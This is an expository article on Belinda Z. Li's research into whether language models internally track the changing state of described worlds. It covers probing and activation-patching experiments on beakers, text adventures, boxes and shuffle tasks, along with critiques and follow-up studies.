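# Belinda Z. Li on whether language models represent the state of the world

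## The question Li set out to answer

Belinda Z. Li is a computer scientist who studies whether language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text from other text, represent the state of the world that a text describes. Her first paper on the subject, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, starts from a scene like those in text adventure games. A room has a chest that contains only a key. The next sentence is "You pick up the key". The chest is now empty, and whatever comes next has to be consistent with that, even though no sentence states it. The player may use the key or do something unrelated, but cannot take an apple out of the chest.

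A human reader works this out without noticing. It is much less obvious that a network trained only to predict text does the same. It may represent the fact that the chest is empty, or it may only have learned which words tend to appear near which others. Those associations could be enough to produce plausible sentences, with occasional errors such as someone taking an apple from the empty chest.

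A model's output doesn't settle this. In a lecture, Andreas (2024), *Language Models as World Models*, Li's doctoral adviser Jacob Andreas used an old example from Eugene Charniak's PhD thesis. Janet wants to buy Jack a top, and Penny tells her not to, because he already has one. GPT-3, a leading model in 2020, continued the story with Penny saying that Jack will get a top and Janet saying that she will get him one. The continuation stays on topic and gives the next line to the right speaker. It is also nonsense. That could be a model with a shaky picture of the situation, or one with no picture at all and excellent statistics about dialogue. (Newer models get this example right, but a right answer is open to the same two readings.)

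### The argument that text is not enough

A year before Li's paper, the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that the answer must be no. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a set of pairs, M ⊆ E × I, each matching an expression in E with a communicative intent in I, which is what someone uses the expression to get across. They also allow for conventional meaning, which stays constant across an expression's uses and must be testable for truth against a model of the world. Both kinds of meaning relate expressions to something outside language. Text-only training data contains only the expressions, so they conclude that it cannot provide enough signal to learn the relation.

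In their best-known illustration, two English speakers stranded on separate islands chat over an undersea telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, and eventually cuts in and impersonates one of them. It manages small talk. But when the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions, the octopus can only offer a stock compliment, because it has never seen a coconut or a rope. It also can't help when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks.

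The argument is stronger when made about the programming language Java than about the octopus, since one could reply that a better octopus would cope. In the Java version, a model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but gets no compiler and no sample inputs and outputs. It is then asked to run a program. Bender and Koller agree that this is unfair, and say that is their point, because nothing in the data shows what programs do when they run, and more code wouldn't show it either. They also say the network's internals don't count as meanings, because they may capture similarity between words but lack an interpretation.

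Bender and Koller discuss a weakness in this argument. Real code on GitHub includes unit tests, short programs that state what another program should return for a given input. They grant that a learner could learn the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developer has equipped it to recognise and interpret them. It's hard to see why that would be necessary. A text predictor has to predict the expected result in a unit test like any other text, and the reliable way to do so is to work out what the program does. Ordinary prose contains similar evidence. For example, a story in which someone opens the chest and finds it empty is evidence about what picking up a key does.

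Chatbots that give good advice about bears don't refute the argument, though. Developers train them on more than text prediction, using human ratings of answers, for example, and Bender and Koller explicitly exempt systems whose training data goes beyond form. A fair test needs a model that learned language from text alone.

Li and colleagues offered their paper as an empirical response to this argument, but they set out to show less than Bender and Koller deny. They use "meaning" in what they call a "narrow sense", which doesn't involve communicative intent. A model has meaning in this sense if it keeps descriptions of the things in a text, updates them as sentences arrive, and keeps them in a form that researchers can query and edit. The empty chest is a good test case because its emptiness follows from the effect of picking something up, and not from the words or grammar of the passage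 alone.

So both papers could be right. Someone who accepts Bender and Koller's definition can agree that a network keeps track of the chest and still object that nothing connects its "chest" to any actual chest, and that the researchers supply the interpretation when they decide what to look for. But such tracking would undermine a different claim, which experiments can test, that these models hold only statistics about which words occur together.

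### Situations and information states

To look for a description of the world inside a network, one first has to say what such a description would contain. Li and colleagues borrowed theirs from dynamic semantics, a branch of linguistics that treats a sentence as an instruction for updating what a listener knows. (A more familiar tradition takes the meaning of a sentence to be the conditions under which it is true.)

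A proposition gives a thing a property, as in *eaten(apple)*, or relates two things, as in *contains(chest, key)*. A situation makes every proposition either true or false. A text almost never determines a single situation, so a listener has an information state, the set of all situations compatible with the text so far. A proposition is true in an information state if it holds in every situation in the set, false if it holds in none, and unknown if it holds in some but not all.

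If only a key and an apple could be in the chest, there are three basic facts to settle: whether the key is in the chest, whether the apple is, and whether someone has eaten the apple. These give eight combinations, and ruling out the two that put an eaten apple in the chest leaves six situations.

| Proposition | Before any text | "The only thing in the chest is an old key" | "You pick up the key" |
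|---|---|---|---|
| *contains(chest, key)* | unknown | true | false |
| *contains(chest, apple)* | unknown | false | false |
| *empty(chest)* | unknown | false | true |
| *eaten(apple)* | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Situations left | 6 | 2 | 2 |

"The only thing in the chest is an old key" rules out four situations and implies that the apple is not in the chest, without mentioning the apple. "You pick up the key" changes both remaining situations without ruling out either. The key moves from the chest to the player, leaving the chest empty. A system that only collected statements would still record the key as being in the chest.

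Andreas gives a reason why a network trained to predict text might represent the state of the world. Stories describe a world that passes through a series of states, governed by the rules of physics and social life rather than those of language. A good way to predict the next sentence, and perhaps the only fully reliable one, is to infer the current state, work out what could happen next, and then describe that. Training may therefore favour such representations, but it isn't guaranteed to find them, since cruder methods also earn a decent score.

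### Looking inside a network

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("beaker" can become "be" and "aker"), and assigns each token a list of numbers. A series of layers then recomputes these lists. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's list, and a further step transforms the result. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden representation. These lists look nothing like the table above, so if the network represents the empty chest at all, it does so as some pattern in the numbers.

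Where to look for a representation of the state depends on the model's architecture. In an encoder-decoder model, an encoder processes the whole input in both directions before a decoder generates any output. BART and T5, the two models in the 2021 paper, work this way. The hidden representation of "chest" in the opening sentence can therefore reflect the fact that the player picks up the key three sentences later. In a decoder-only model, such as GPT, Llama or Pythia, each token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the representation of the first "chest" can't reflect the key's removal. That information has to be stored at a later token, or the model has to work it out when needed. Most current chatbots are based on the decoder-only design, so a finding about BART doesn't necessarily apply to them.

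To read a fact out, researchers train a probe, a small classifier whose input is a hidden representation and whose output is a guess at the fact. They freeze the language model, collect texts for which they know the true state (a game engine knows where every object is), train the probe on some of the texts and test it on others. For the text adventures, Li and colleagues used a probe that computes, for each of the answers true, false and unknown,

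score = pᵀ W h

Here h is the hidden representation, p is a list of numbers representing the proposition, and W is a grid of numbers, with a separate grid for each answer. The probe learns only these grids, and it picks the answer with the highest score.

The probe has to be this simple because a large network might learn to follow the story by itself, and its success would then not be evidence about the language model. As Andreas puts it, a linear map can do little more than translate, so if it recovers the fact, the fact was already there. That is reasonable to presume but hasn't been proved, which is one reason for running controls.

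The other reason is that probes can score well for uninteresting reasons. Most things in a story stay as they were. In one of the 2021 tests, assuming that nothing changes gave the right state for 63 per cent of objects. Researchers therefore compare a probe with that kind of guess, and with a guess that every object is in its most common state. They also train the same probe on a network with random weights, which shows how much it can extract from the text without what the model has learned. In a control task, they might have the probe predict the state of the chest from the hidden representation of a different object. The probe's margin over these controls is much stronger evidence than its raw accuracy.

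Even a good margin doesn't show exactly what the probe has found. When a listener at the lecture asked about this, Andreas conceded that the models in these experiments probably keep, for each object, the most recent text about it and what that text implies. This is less than the term "world model" suggests, but the implications still matter because they include facts such as "the chest is empty."

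Even if a probe can read a fact from a hidden representation, the model may not use that fact. A hidden representation holds hundreds or thousands of numbers, and later layers may ignore the pattern the probe found. To find out, researchers have to intervene in the model's computation. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs, copy some hidden representations from one run (the source) into the other (the target), and see whether the output changes. Suppose the player picks up the key in the source text and only looks at it in the target text. If copying the representations of "chest" stops the model from writing that the player takes the key out of the chest, then the model was using something in them.

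Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, a paper with Li as its last author, measure the size of such an effect as

(patched − target) / (source − target)

where each term is the raw score that the model gives to an answer in that run. The result is 0 if the patch did nothing and 1 if it fully reproduced the source's output. One caution applies to patching in general: a hidden representation carries many things at once, and copying it moves all of them. To credit the effect to one fact, the two inputs should differ in as little else as possible.

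### From one paper to a thesis about models

The 2021 paper used both methods, and reported that a linear probe could recover much of the state of simple worlds and that swapping representations changed what the models wrote. Li's master's thesis, *Measuring and Manipulating State Representations in Neural Language Models* (2023), supervised by Andreas, examined the models' mistakes. In it, Li treats word statistics and world representations as compatible explanations, and says that either or both could apply to a given model. If a model does represent the world, it might write about an apple coming out of an empty chest because it has the state wrong, with an apple still in the chest, or because it has the state right but writes a sentence that doesn't fit it. The thesis describes how to tell these errors apart and how to correct some errors of state with extra training.

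Li completed her doctorate in 2026. She was still a PhD candidate when she spoke at the University of Chicago in March, and the notice for her seminar at Argonne National Laboratory describes the degree as recently completed. The latest affiliation on her papers (Guo and colleagues, June 2026) is MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science.

By then the question about the chest had become part of a broader thesis. Li began her Chicago talk, *World Models, User Models, and Self Models in AI Systems* (Li, 2026), with three persistent failures: language models make up facts, adapt poorly to the people using them, and give explanations that don't match what they did. She doesn't regard these failures as inevitable in neural networks. She claims that language models learn structured internal models of the world, of the user and of themselves, and that developers can use these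 internal models to build more reliable systems.

The evidence differs for the three kinds of model. Li studies models of the world by looking inside networks for representations of state and the algorithms that update them. To model the user, she adds an external Bayesian framework, which revises probabilities as answers come in, so that the language model can ask people about their preferences and keep track of them. To model the self, she trains language models to explain their own workings, as in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). The claim that language models build these three kinds of model by learning to predict text fits the work on world state best, because in the other two cases the researchers supply much of the structure or training.

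## Reading and swapping states inside a model

The 2021 experiments needed texts for which a computer could supply the true state at every point, and Li and colleagues used two sources. Alchemy is a collection of human-written instructions for draining, pouring and mixing seven beakers of coloured liquid. Each text opens with a fixed-format line listing the contents of every beaker, so a careful reader can always work out what each one holds. TextWorld generates text adventures, whose transcripts start with a description of a room and continue with the player's actions and the game's replies. Some facts are unknown, such as the contents of a drawer the player has never looked inside.

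The game engine records which facts are true, but not which of them a reader could know. The researchers therefore trained a separate copy of BART to predict the facts from the transcript, and labeled a fact "unknown" wherever its prediction was uncertain. This method is looser than the definition of an information state, because a fact that holds in nearly every game can count as known before the player has seen it.

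The two models, BART and T5, are small by current standards, with 139 million and 220 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Both had already been trained on large collections of ordinary text (pretraining). Li and colleagues then trained them further (fine-tuning) to predict the next instruction in Alchemy or the next action and reply in TextWorld. The models were never given the states themselves. After fine-tuning, the researchers froze each encoder and trained a probe on it.

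The probe has three parts:

- The proposition embedder turns a proposition into numbers. It phrases the proposition as a sentence, such as "the first beaker has 2 green", runs that through the same encoder and averages the result over the tokens.
- The localizer chooses which hidden representations of the text to read. In TextWorld it averages over all mentions of the object. In Alchemy it averages over the words that gave the beaker's contents in the opening line.
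- The classifier is the linear map that compares the two.

In Alchemy, the probe reads the encoder's representations of the words that give a beaker's original contents. Those words come before any instruction, so the probe can do better than repeat the original contents only if the encoder has included the effect of later instructions in those representations.

### What the probe recovered

Li and colleagues scored the probe in two ways. The score per entity is the share of beakers, or of TextWorld objects and pairs of objects, for which the probe gets every proposition right. The score per whole state is much stricter, because it is the share of texts for which the probe gets everything right. A probe that is right about each beaker 75 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would get all seven right in about 13 per cent of texts.

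| Percentage correct | Alchemy, whole states | Alchemy, per beaker | TextWorld, whole states | TextWorld, per entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 14.3 | 75.5 | 53.8 | 96.9 |
| BART | 7.6 | 75.0 | 48.7 | 95.2 |
| T5, pretrained but not fine-tuned | 4.3 | 74.1 | 38.9 | 94.3 |
| Network fine-tuned but not pretrained | 1.5 | 62.8 | 14.4 | 81.2 |
| Network with random weights | 0.4 | 64.9 | 11.3 | 74.5 |
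| Guess that nothing changed | 0.0 | 62.7 | 9.7 | 74.1 |
| Guess the most common state | 0.0 | 32.4 | 1.8 | 81.8 |

The 75.5 per cent for beakers is only about 11 points better than the baselines, which are 62.7 per cent for guessing that nothing changed and 64.9 per cent for a probe on a random network. The gap for whole states in TextWorld is much wider.

Most of the probe's margin on individual entities comes from pretraining. With T5 that has not been fine-tuned, the probe still gets the state of 74.1 per cent of beakers right, while with a network trained only on Alchemy texts it does no better than guessing that nothing changed. The models therefore learned most of what the probe detects from ordinary text rather than from thousands of paragraphs about beakers. Fine-tuning matters more for recovering whole states, where T5's accuracy falls from 14.3 to 4.3 per cent without it.

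The information is also in the model's own format. When Li and colleagues replaced the sentence-based embedder with a hand-built list of amounts and colours, passed through a small network, the share of beakers whose state was correctly read from BART fell from 75.0 to 45.7 per cent.

To find where the information sits, they next trained a separate probe for each word of the opening line in Alchemy. Probes on words about the beaker in question worked best, especially on the colour word, while probes on words about any other beaker barely beat the 32.4 per cent from always guessing the most common state. This is consistent with the encoder storing information about each beaker at the words that introduce it.

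TextWorld gave a much weaker result. A probe reading T5's representations of the right object was correct for 94.6 per cent of entities, against 93.2 per cent for one reading those of a different object. The encoder may spread the state across the text, or the facts may be so predictable that a probe can recover them from almost any token. Later mentions were still somewhat more informative. A probe reading only the last mention of each object got 58.6 per cent of whole states right, against 51.5 per cent for one reading only the first.

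### Swapping one beaker for another

The probe results don't show that the decoder uses the information the probe found. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues took pairs of Alchemy texts with the same opening line. Each text in a pair ended by emptying a different beaker, for example the first beaker in text A and the second in text B. They encoded both texts, then replaced the hidden representations of the words introducing the second beaker in text A with the corresponding representations from text B.

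If the representations in the mixture stand for what the beakers hold, the decoder should treat both beakers as empty and not write instructions to drain, pour or mix either one, even though no one wrote a text that matches the mixture.

With the mixture, 75.4 per cent of T5's instructions were consistent with both beakers being empty, compared with 37.9 per cent with the first text's encoding and 29.1 per cent with the second's. For BART, the share rose to 57.7 per cent, from 20.4 and 16.1. Even with an unaltered encoding, T5 sometimes used the beaker that the text had just emptied, so the realistic maximum is slightly below 100 per cent. Its instructions were consistent with that one beaker being empty in 93.0 per cent of cases for the first text and 87.2 per cent for the second.

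So the decoder does use something in the representations of those few words, which no probe score could have shown.

Li and colleagues were cautious about how far their results extend. Even the better headline result, 53.8 per cent of whole states, came from tasks that most people would find very simple. The swap connects representations to behaviour only in a general way. It doesn't show where the models' mistakes come from, a question Li took up in her master's thesis. A world with a handful of beakers is also much simpler than Bender and Koller's coconut catapult example.

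In *Baked-in State Probing*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2022) report a finding that fits poorly with the swap result. They fine-tuned BART on Alchemy in the same way and built 100 items for which they could list every instruction that was possible in the current state. They then checked whether the instruction BART rated most probable was a possible one. It was in 48 per cent of cases, compared with about 46 per cent for picking at random. They concluded that the model either doesn't capture the state or doesn't use it. Two versions of BART that were also trained to write out the state scored 70 and 74 per cent, so higher scores were achievable.

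With 100 items, the test could easily miss a small ability. The training texts also differed. For the swap, Li and colleagues used models fine-tuned on instructions generated from templates, which made the outputs easy to check automatically, whereas Toshniwal and colleagues used instructions written by people. BART's probe scores were much higher on template text (88.2 per cent of beakers and 35.9 per cent of whole states), so the swap results may reflect the models' best performance.

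### How much of it was tracking

The most damaging criticism came from two linguists, Kim and Schuster (2023). Li gave them the model outputs and details of how she had prepared the data. *Entity Tracking in Language Models* sorted the Alchemy cases by difficulty.

An instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so 62.7 per cent of the beakers in the test still had their original contents. Another 24.9 per cent started with liquid and ended up empty. These are also easy, because an instruction like "Drain the fourth beaker" gives the answer whatever the beaker held before. The remaining 12.4 per cent require a reader to combine the starting contents with what happened next. For example, if the first beaker has 1 green and someone pours in 3 red and mixes, it now has 4 brown.

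The probe was right 86.8 per cent of the time on the easy cases and 3.1 per cent on the others. These figures imply that more than 99 per cent of its correct answers came from easy cases.

The appendix to the 2021 paper already contained some evidence of this. The probe on BART got 13.3 per cent of the untouched beakers wrong but 44.6 per cent of those whose contents had changed. Its wrong answers were always either the beaker's original contents (36.8 per cent of errors) or "empty" (63.2 per cent). So the probe was in effect classifying each beaker as unchanged or empty, and it almost never detected a change from one set of contents to another.

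It still had to choose correctly between those two answers. Guessing "same as before" every time would get about 72 per cent of the easy cases right, well below 86.8. The encoder therefore represents emptied beakers differently from untouched ones, and does so at the words that describe them as full. This is the kind of fact illustrated by the chest in the 2021 paper's opening example, but it is much less than a running record of what every container holds.

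The low score on hard cases also depends on the use of a linear probe. When Li and colleagues trained a full BART decoder to write out the final state from the same encodings, it got 53.5 per cent of whole Alchemy states right, against 7.6 per cent for the linear probe. A decoder is large enough to do some of the state tracking itself, but the same approach got nothing right with a randomly initialised network, so pretraining must have supplied something useful that a linear probe can't extract. Nobody has broken down the 53.5 per cent into easy and hard cases.

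Kim and Schuster also objected to the other two experiments. Many TextWorld facts never vary, such as which room the chest of drawers is in, and always giving the most common answer from the training data scores 88.5 per cent. The probe's 96.9 per cent still removes almost three quarters of the remaining errors, so the objection weakens this result less than the one from Alchemy. The probe rarely erred on whether something was open or locked, and did worst on which room lies east of which (11.8 per cent wrong). A reader can learn that the key is in the drawer from the single line in which the player puts it there, but working out the layout means combining lines that may be far apart. This pattern fits Andreas's concession that these models probably keep the latest text about each object and what it implies.

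Their simpler complaint about the swap is that the transplanted beaker had always just been drained completely, so the experiment may show only that the word "drain" marks the beaker it applies to and that the decoder responds to that mark. The swap is still good evidence that the decoder uses a mark meaning roughly "this beaker is empty", but not that the transplanted representation contained the beaker's full state. A stronger version would use operations whose wording doesn't reveal the outcome, such as pouring two units out of a beaker of four, and check that the model then treats the beaker as holding two.

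### The boxes task

Kim and Schuster did not settle whether the 2021 tests or the models were at fault, and built a new test that uses only the models' outputs. Seven boxes contain everyday objects, up to three in each. A text lists the contents and then describes up to twelve operations, such as "Move the car from Box 1 to Box 3" or "Remove the car from Box 1". The model must complete a sentence like "Box 3 contains" by naming every object in the box and no others.

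They designed it to block the shortcuts they had found in Alchemy. Objects go into boxes at random, so knowing what usually goes where doesn't help, and no operation empties a box outright. They reported accuracy separately by the number of operations that had affected the box, so that good results on easy cases wouldn't obscure failures on hard ones. Their baseline, which picked up to three objects from those mentioned in the same clause as the box, was also demanding.

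After seeing two worked examples, GPT-3 and Flan-T5 (a version of T5 trained to follow instructions) mostly repeated the boxes' original contents. Only GPT-3.5 consistently beat the baseline, and it still got more than a quarter of the boxes exactly right after seven operations. Changing the wording between the worked examples and the test lowered its accuracy only slightly, so it wasn't just filling in a template.

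Computer code in its training data seemed to set GPT-3.5 apart. Of six GPT models, the three trained on a lot of code, including one with no training on human feedback, outperformed the three that weren't. In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) tested this idea on pairs of open models in which one model had extra training on code. The extra training clearly helped the larger Llama 2 models and DeepSeek, but helped some smaller models only slightly. Their best model answered correctly for 64.9 per cent of the boxes that at least one operation had affected.

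T5 also learned the task almost perfectly after fine-tuning on boxes, while an identical network without pretraining learned to answer "empty" nearly every time. So pretraining on text had given T5 something that helped it learn the task, even though this didn't show in its answers before fine-tuning.

The finding about GPT-3.5 is out of date, and Kim and Schuster's appendix already shows GPT-4 doing considerably better. In *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025) described three people in a line swapping places, then asked models whether one was to the left or right of another. GPT-3.5 fell to 54 per cent accuracy, about chance, after a single swap, whereas GPT-4o stayed between 96 and 100 per cent for up to ten swaps without writing out its reasoning. In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language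 Models* (2026), leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models can track variables that are simply given new values, but they still lose accuracy on long sequences when each update depends on the current state, and they drop almost to zero on the hardest problems.

### Comparing models with people

Keeping track of seven numbered boxes is an odd way to measure reading, and few people could do it in their heads. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) used short stories instead in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*. In one example, someone tidying her room puts a key in a basket, notices a photo there, then moves the key to a box and the photo to a bag. The question is then where the key is. Harder levels have more objects, places and moves.

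The researchers recruited 48 people, who had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. Leaving out people who scored below half on a task, participants named the right place 75.3 per cent of the time and chose the right one of two options 79.3 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell as the stories got more complicated, from 87.2 to 65.0 per cent when participants had to name the place. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference.

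In the two-option version for models, the character takes the key from where it is in one continuation and from somewhere else in the other. A model passes if it gives the correct continuation the higher probability. Pythia, a family of open models, scored 53.5 per cent, close to chance, at 70 million parameters and 89.6 per cent at 12 billion, reaching human level by 410 million. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5, with 72 billion, scored near 100 per cent at every level.

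Replacing the objects with invented words, or with absurd objects like a volcano in a drawer, changed accuracy by no more than 3 percentage points, so word associations don't explain the result. It shows that the boxes task demanded more than ordinary reading does, but it doesn't settle the argument about code, because Pythia's training data includes some code.

The "human level" comparison needs some care because the people were reading under time pressure, while a model can draw on every earlier token when it answers. The question is also easier than the one about boxes because it asks where an object is, not what a place contains. In every example story in the paper, one can answer using only the last sentence that says where the object went. People may do this too, but it doesn't require an up-to-date picture of the room.

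A high score shows that a model can get the right answer from the text, and controls such as invented words can rule out particular shortcuts. But the score can't show whether the model updated a state as it read or worked out the answer when the question arrived. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looked inside models and found that, on the boxes task, they appear to work out the answer when the question arrives.

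Low scores are even harder to interpret, because a model may have the information and fail at something else the test requires. For example, training the models in OLMo 2, another open family, to follow instructions raised their accuracy at naming the place by as much as 52 percentage points, but did not improve their accuracy at choosing between two continuations. Before that training, the smallest model already chose correctly 88.5 per cent of the time, yet anyone who had only asked it questions would have concluded that it couldn't follow the story.

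## How models compute a changing state

In 2025 Li turned from whether models represent a changing state to how they compute it. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) uses a much simpler task than the ones with beakers or boxes. The model reads a series of rearrangements of a row of objects, as in a shell game, and has to give their final order.

Shuffling is a useful test because many other tracking problems can be restated as shuffles. In 1986 the computer scientist David Barrington proved that tracking shuffles of five or more objects is as hard as any problem in a class called NC¹. The class includes evaluating a true-or-false expression and simulating a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states according to its input. Each such problem can be translated into a series of shuffles of five objects whose final order gives the answer.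 A model that has learned to track shuffles may still use a different method to follow a story.

Three objects are easier to track. If three cups sit at the corners of a triangle, every shuffle amounts to turning the triangle, flipping it over, or both. A network only needs to record whether the number of flips is odd or even and how far the triangle has turned, counting turns backwards while it is face down. It can do this in a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence of shuffles.

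### Four ways to follow the cups

Suppose the cups start in the order ABC, and someone swaps positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again, then 1 and 3. The obvious method is to apply one swap at a time:

ABC → BAC → BCA → CBA → ABC

The cups end where they began. In the sequential algorithm, each layer of the network carries out one of these steps.

The associative algorithm combines the swaps before applying them to any cups. The first two swaps together move the front cup to the back (ABC becomes BCA). The last two together move the back cup to the front (ABC becomes CAB). These moves cancel out, so the final order is ABC. The method works because grouping doesn't affect the result: a₁a₂a₃a₄ = (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄). A network can combine all the pairs in one layer, then pairs of pairs in the next, so 100 swaps need about seven layers instead of 100 steps. The intermediate layers compute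 what a group of swaps would do to any starting order, rather than the order of the cups after each swap.

The parity-associative algorithm first determines whether the number of swaps is even or odd. An even number can turn ABC only into ABC, BCA or CAB, while an odd number gives BAC, ACB or CBA. After four swaps, the network can rule out half of the six arrangements before it has worked out where any cup is. It then picks among the remaining three by combining stretches, as above. Any more complicated shuffle is also equivalent to an even or odd number of swaps, so this first step always applies.

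Finally, a parallel algorithm would compute the whole answer in a fixed number of layers. A model could do this for three objects by counting flips and turns, but nobody knows such a method for five objects.

To tell these apart, Li and her co-authors combined probes with a form of activation patching. They used two sequences that differed only in the first shuffle and patched the first few tokens at a chosen layer. If the answer changed to match the other sequence, those tokens still carried the effect of the first shuffle. If it didn't, the effect had already moved to later tokens.

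| Algorithm | Probe for the current order | Number of early tokens that must be replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Accuracy rises in a straight line with depth | Grows by one with each layer |
| Parallel | Accuracy reaches 100 per cent at a fixed layer | Few are enough before that layer; after it, even replacing all the earlier tokens has no effect |
| Associative | Accuracy roughly doubles with each layer | Roughly doubles with each layer |
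| Parity-associative | As for associative, but a probe for odd or even succeeds much earlier | Roughly doubles for a partial effect; after the early layers, a full effect needs the whole sequence |

### What the trained models did

Li and colleagues generated a million sequences of 100 shuffles, using sets of three and five objects. They trained models on 90 per cent of the data to give the objects' order after every shuffle, and kept the rest for analysis. Most runs started from Pythia-160M, a small decoder-only model pretrained on ordinary text. Others used GPT-2 or different sizes of Pythia, sometimes starting from random weights.

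The trained models fell into two groups, one matching the associative pattern and the other the parity-associative pattern. Sometimes two models ended up in different groups when only the order of their training examples differed. The groups also had different attention patterns. In parity-associative models, some attention heads (the units that carry out attention within a layer) concentrated on shuffles equivalent to an odd number of swaps. With three objects, the strongest head in a parity-associative model did this at 90 per cent of the sequence lengths tested, compared with about 3 per cent for the strongest head in an associative model.

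No model showed signs of step-by-step simulation, partly because Pythia-160M has 12 layers and couldn't process 100 shuffles at one per layer. More surprisingly, none used the parallel algorithm on three objects, where a fixed number of layers would have been enough.

Both groups were nearly perfect up to about the length they had trained on, and then their accuracy fell sharply. Associative models generally handled longer sequences than parity-associative models did. Parity-associative models still correctly predicted whether the answer was odd or even at lengths where they no longer got the order right. In a separate experiment, the researchers lengthened the training sequences in stages. Every model learned to handle 25 shuffles, but only the associative ones could then handle 50 without further training.

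Earlier training influenced which algorithm a model learned. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm and randomly initialised ones the parity-associative, while GPT-2 models split about evenly whether or not they were pretrained. Models first trained to predict only parity (odd or even) were pushed towards the parity-associative algorithm, even if they were pretrained Pythia models. Randomly initialised models all learned the associative algorithm if they were first trained to predict the next token in artificial documents where certain tokens tended to occur together. Documents of random tokens had no such effect, so the statistical structure of the text seems to have mattered. In MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025), Li said that models which adopt a heuristic early in training build it into their mechanisms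 and tend to generalise worse.

The paper cautions that any model using the associative algorithm must show the associative pattern, but that a model doing something messier may show it too. It also leaves open whether models use either mechanism for situations described in natural language. MIT suggested that larger models such as GPT-4.1 would probably behave similarly after the same training, because size made little difference in the experiments. But the experiments used small models trained on one artificial task, so this is a long extrapolation.

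### Learning from code instead of labels

The training data for these models gave the correct order after every shuffle, an advantage that readers of ordinary text don't have. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) turns the same task into next-token prediction. Its texts are records of a Python session in which commands shuffle the values of five variables and occasional print statements show part of the result. A model has to learn to track the values to predict what the print statements will show.

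Qwen3-0.6B, a small pretrained language model, could track simple swaps when the print statements were frequent, but failed as they became sparser. It never learned the version in which each command could rearrange all the variables at once. A transformer (the attention-based design behind all the language models discussed so far) trained from scratch also failed at this version. *Learning State-Tracking from Code*, the version of the study presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, reports the same failure.

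A different kind of network, called DeltaNet, learned the task and extended it to longer sequences. It carries a fixed-size grid of numbers forward and updates it at each token, partly by multiplying it by

I − βkkᵀ

where I leaves the grid unchanged, k is a direction the network chooses and β controls the strength of the change. When β is 2, this is a reflection, and swapping two values is also a reflection: it leaves their sum alone and reverses the sign of their difference. A DeltaNet that had to keep β at 1 or below failed. In the successful one, a single head had settled on values near 2, and restricting that head alone damaged the tracking.

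The transformers' failure is consistent with the earlier success. Li's models learned from 900,000 sequences with a full answer at every step, whereas the networks that Siems and colleagues trained from scratch had 15,000 traces with partial answers at intervals. A transformer can evidently carry out the computation, but it may not learn to do so if the text shows the state only occasionally. Stories show even less of the state, although the changes in them are usually simpler than a full reshuffle of five things.

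In real code, a reader also can't always tell what a command did. If a program swaps two variables on a simulated coin flip, both orders are possible until a later print statement rules one out. The model then has to keep something like an information state, with a probability for each possibility. Siems and colleagues show that even networks like DeltaNet can have trouble doing this. Each time the text rules out a possibility, the model should scale up the remaining probabilities so they add to 1, but a linear update can't do that. In the worst cases, the stored numbers halve each time until they vanish.

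### Pretrained models and the boxes

Tang and colleagues studied the boxes task in models that had not been trained for it, mainly CodeLlama-13B, which had extra training on code. The texts ended in a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the", and they trained probes on the hidden representation of the final "the".

If a model updates a full record of the boxes as it reads, a probe at the end of the text might be able to recover the location of every object. For the objects mentioned in the text, the accuracy of such a probe stayed below 0.3, with chance at about 0.12. A simpler probe, which only predicted whether each object was in the box named in the question, reached almost 0.9, with chance at about 0.5. That accuracy somewhat overstates the probe's performance, because most objects are not in the box. Of the objects it predicted to be in the box, 57 per cent were there, and it identified 63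 per cent of the objects that were there. Probes on the box numbers in earlier sentences did far worse, and only 13 per cent of the objects they placed in a box were there.

The model also doesn't appear to replay the changes in order once it reaches the question. If it did, earlier contents of the box would appear in earlier layers and later contents in later ones, but the probes found them all at around the same depth. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant sentences in parallel when it reaches the box number in the question. For an object that someone has put in a box, attention heads link that number to its mention in an earlier sentence, pass on the sentence's position, and then retrieve the object from the sentence.

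The model handles removal differently. When the text says to remove a hat from Box 0, the model attaches a kind of tag to the word "hat" that makes it a less likely answer later. The tag isn't tied to Box 0. Erasing it at the word "hat" could bring the hat back into the model's answer, but erasing the corresponding signal at the box number did not. This crude method always works in the original task because each object exists only once and a removed object is in no box.

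Tang and colleagues used this finding to predict mistakes that the original test couldn't reveal. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model wrongly treated the object as gone.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove it from Box 0 | 84 | 49 |
| There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56 | 27 |
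| The text removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | 62 | 1 |

For the hat and the pills, erasing the tag at a single layer restored the missing object in 59 to 74 per cent of the failures. Predicting new errors and then repairing many of them is stronger evidence for a mechanism than any probe score. But the peach example shows that a global tag can't fully explain how the larger model works, since that model almost always handled an object's return correctly.

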